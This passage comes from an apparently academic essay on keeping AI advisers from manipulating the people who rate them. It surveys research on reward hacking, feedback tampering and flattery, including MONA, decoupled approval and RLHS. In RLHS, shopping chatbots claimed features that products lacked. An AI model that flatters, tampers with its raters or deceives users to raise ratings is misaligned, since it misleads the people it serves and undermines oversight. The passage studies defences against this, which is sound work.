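Here each $\Delta$ is a gain over the base policy, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under that policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's. With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and $\chi^2=1$, the true value must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. With the same $r$ and proxy gain but $\chi^2=4$, the lower bound is $-0.25$ standard deviations, so the true value may have fallen. A high score is more trustworthy when the adviser earned it in conversations much like ordinary ones.

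Laidlaw and colleagues optimized a proxy in five environments, with and without a penalty for departing from the base policy. In all five, the results were worse than the base policy's without a penalty and better with the right one. The kind of penalty mattered in a simulation of diabetes care, where the true score was $-72.6$ for the base policy and $-599$ for optimization without a penalty (all figures in thousands). Penalizing unusual doses of insulin gave about $-74$, which is no improvement over the base policy. Doses that are each only slightly low can still add up to a dangerous glucose level. Penalizing unusual combinations of glucose levels and doses gave $-47.6$, close to the $-43.4$ from training on the true score.

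The same distinction matters for an adviser that talks with someone for seven months. Each message may look like one a decent careers adviser would send, while together they lead to an outcome that ordinary advice seldom produces, such as the user no longer asking anyone else. A limit on the style of single messages would miss this. Limiting where the conversations lead would have a better chance of catching it.

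The theorem is harder to apply to autonomy than to traffic. To estimate $r$, somebody has to measure authenticity in ordinary conditions, at least for a sample. The base policy also has to be acceptable, since staying close to manipulative sales talk doesn't protect anyone. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues reported results at the strength that gave the best true score. An institution that can't observe the true score couldn't choose the strength this way.

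### Changing what earns the reward

Some methods keep the criterion but change which of the system's actions get credit for it. Uesato and colleagues proposed one, decoupled approval, out of concern that a personal assistant might learn to make its user easier to satisfy. The system takes one action and asks for a rating of another, drawn separately from the same range of behaviour. Suppose flattery puts the pharmacist in such a good mood that she adds three points to every rating that evening. Ordinary training would credit those points to the flattering message. Decoupled approval credits them to whichever message was drawn for rating, so on average flattery gains nothing over other messages.

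In the world of apples and blocks, the best version tampered in 6% of episodes, the same as an agent that couldn't reach its feedback. It collected 13.7 points, compared with 14.8 for that agent and 1.0 for the ordinary agent. Part of the improvement came from rating each action on its own merits instead of rewarding long-run totals. That change alone reduced tampering to 18%.

The guarantee holds only if the tampering adds the same amount to every rating, as a good mood might. An adviser that changes what the pharmacist values breaks this assumption. After months of praise for teaching, she will rate messages in favour of teaching higher and messages against it lower. Separating the action from the rating then no longer protects her, because the messages that influence her are the ones whose ratings have risen.

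In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues remove the reward for long plans. They train a system to maximize only its reward for the current step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. The system gains nothing now from making its future ratings easier to earn. In the programming experiment, this model earned less reward than the ordinary model given the same feedback, but its programs did much better on the held-out tests. An adviser trained this way would have no incentive to spend the spring making the pharmacist easier to please in the autumn.

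The system would still have an incentive to please her tonight. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method can't prevent hacking in a single step, such as a flattering answer, and that the system can still gain by misleading the overseer who makes the forecast. They also expect the method to give up good strategies that no overseer would foresee, and they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

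Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take the opposite view of forecasts, because people who rate advice on the spot are predicting how it will turn out, and the adviser can distort that prediction. The researchers trained some shopping chatbots on immediate ratings and others on ratings that simulated users gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Then 200 real people used one of the two types to shop for a product with a required feature, such as a certain screen resolution. They rated the service before and after learning whether they had got that feature. True utility in the table is −1 for a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price available divided by the price paid.

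| Result with real shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the two chatbots apart at the time, even though one had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Delayed ratings are therefore a clear improvement when the problem is a false belief about facts.

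But the researchers gave each shopper a requirement before the conversation began, and the chatbot couldn't change it. The pharmacist has no fixed requirement. If she rates her adviser after a year of teaching, she uses whatever values she has by then, and her later gladness has all the weaknesses already described. Farquhar and colleagues also object to hindsight because they found that when approval depended on how things turned out, a system that maximized only its immediate reward could again gain by arranging the later steps.

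Each side has identified a real weakness. An adviser can sway a forecast by persuasion in the moment and can arrange an outcome over time. For autonomy, the worry is that the adviser will change the person who gives the rating. One compromise would be for the pharmacist to write down, before she first talks with the adviser, what would count as having been well advised, and to leave the note with somebody else. A year later she could judge the advice against it. The note would keep part of the standard beyond the adviser's influence, but it would also count any good change of mind in between as a failure. She could explain such a change, but the adviser might have helped shape the explanation.

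### Acting only on informed consent

A more radical proposal is to stop measuring autonomy in order to increase it, and to let an AI system act only with informed consent. On a simple definition, a person gives informed consent to a plan if she wants the system to carry it out and understands what will happen if it does. The system would not make decisions for her without permission or assume it knew what was good for her, and she would keep the right to make bad decisions. There seems to be no score for the system to inflate, as long as nobody rewards it for collecting more consent.

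But consent is itself an observable criterion. Checking that the pharmacist wants the plan requires her to report that she endorses it, and checking that she understands it requires her to explain it or answer questions. An influencer can produce both kinds of evidence. Making consent a condition instead of a goal doesn't remove the pressure to obtain it. If a company earns £500 when its adviser enrols her on a course and nothing when she declines, her consent is worth £500 to the company, just as if the company were paid for her signature.

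The proposal is more promising if whoever asks for consent gains nothing from the answer. The adviser could earn the same fee whether she enrols or not, and someone with no link to the company could ask the question, in words the adviser didn't choose. Refusing should take no more effort than agreeing, and the adviser shouldn't be allowed to ask every evening until she says yes. Under these rules, her consent could still be mistaken, but the company would have much less reason to manufacture it.

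Consent also works better for some kinds of help than others. The pharmacist can understand what would happen if the adviser sent an application or shared her chat logs. She can't give equally informed consent to seven months of conversation that may change what she cares about, because neither she nor the adviser knows at the start what she will come to value. She could agree in stages and review the conversation with someone else at each stage. But the earlier stages would still have influenced her by the time she gave her later agreements, so her first agreement and any refusal along the way would deserve the most weight.
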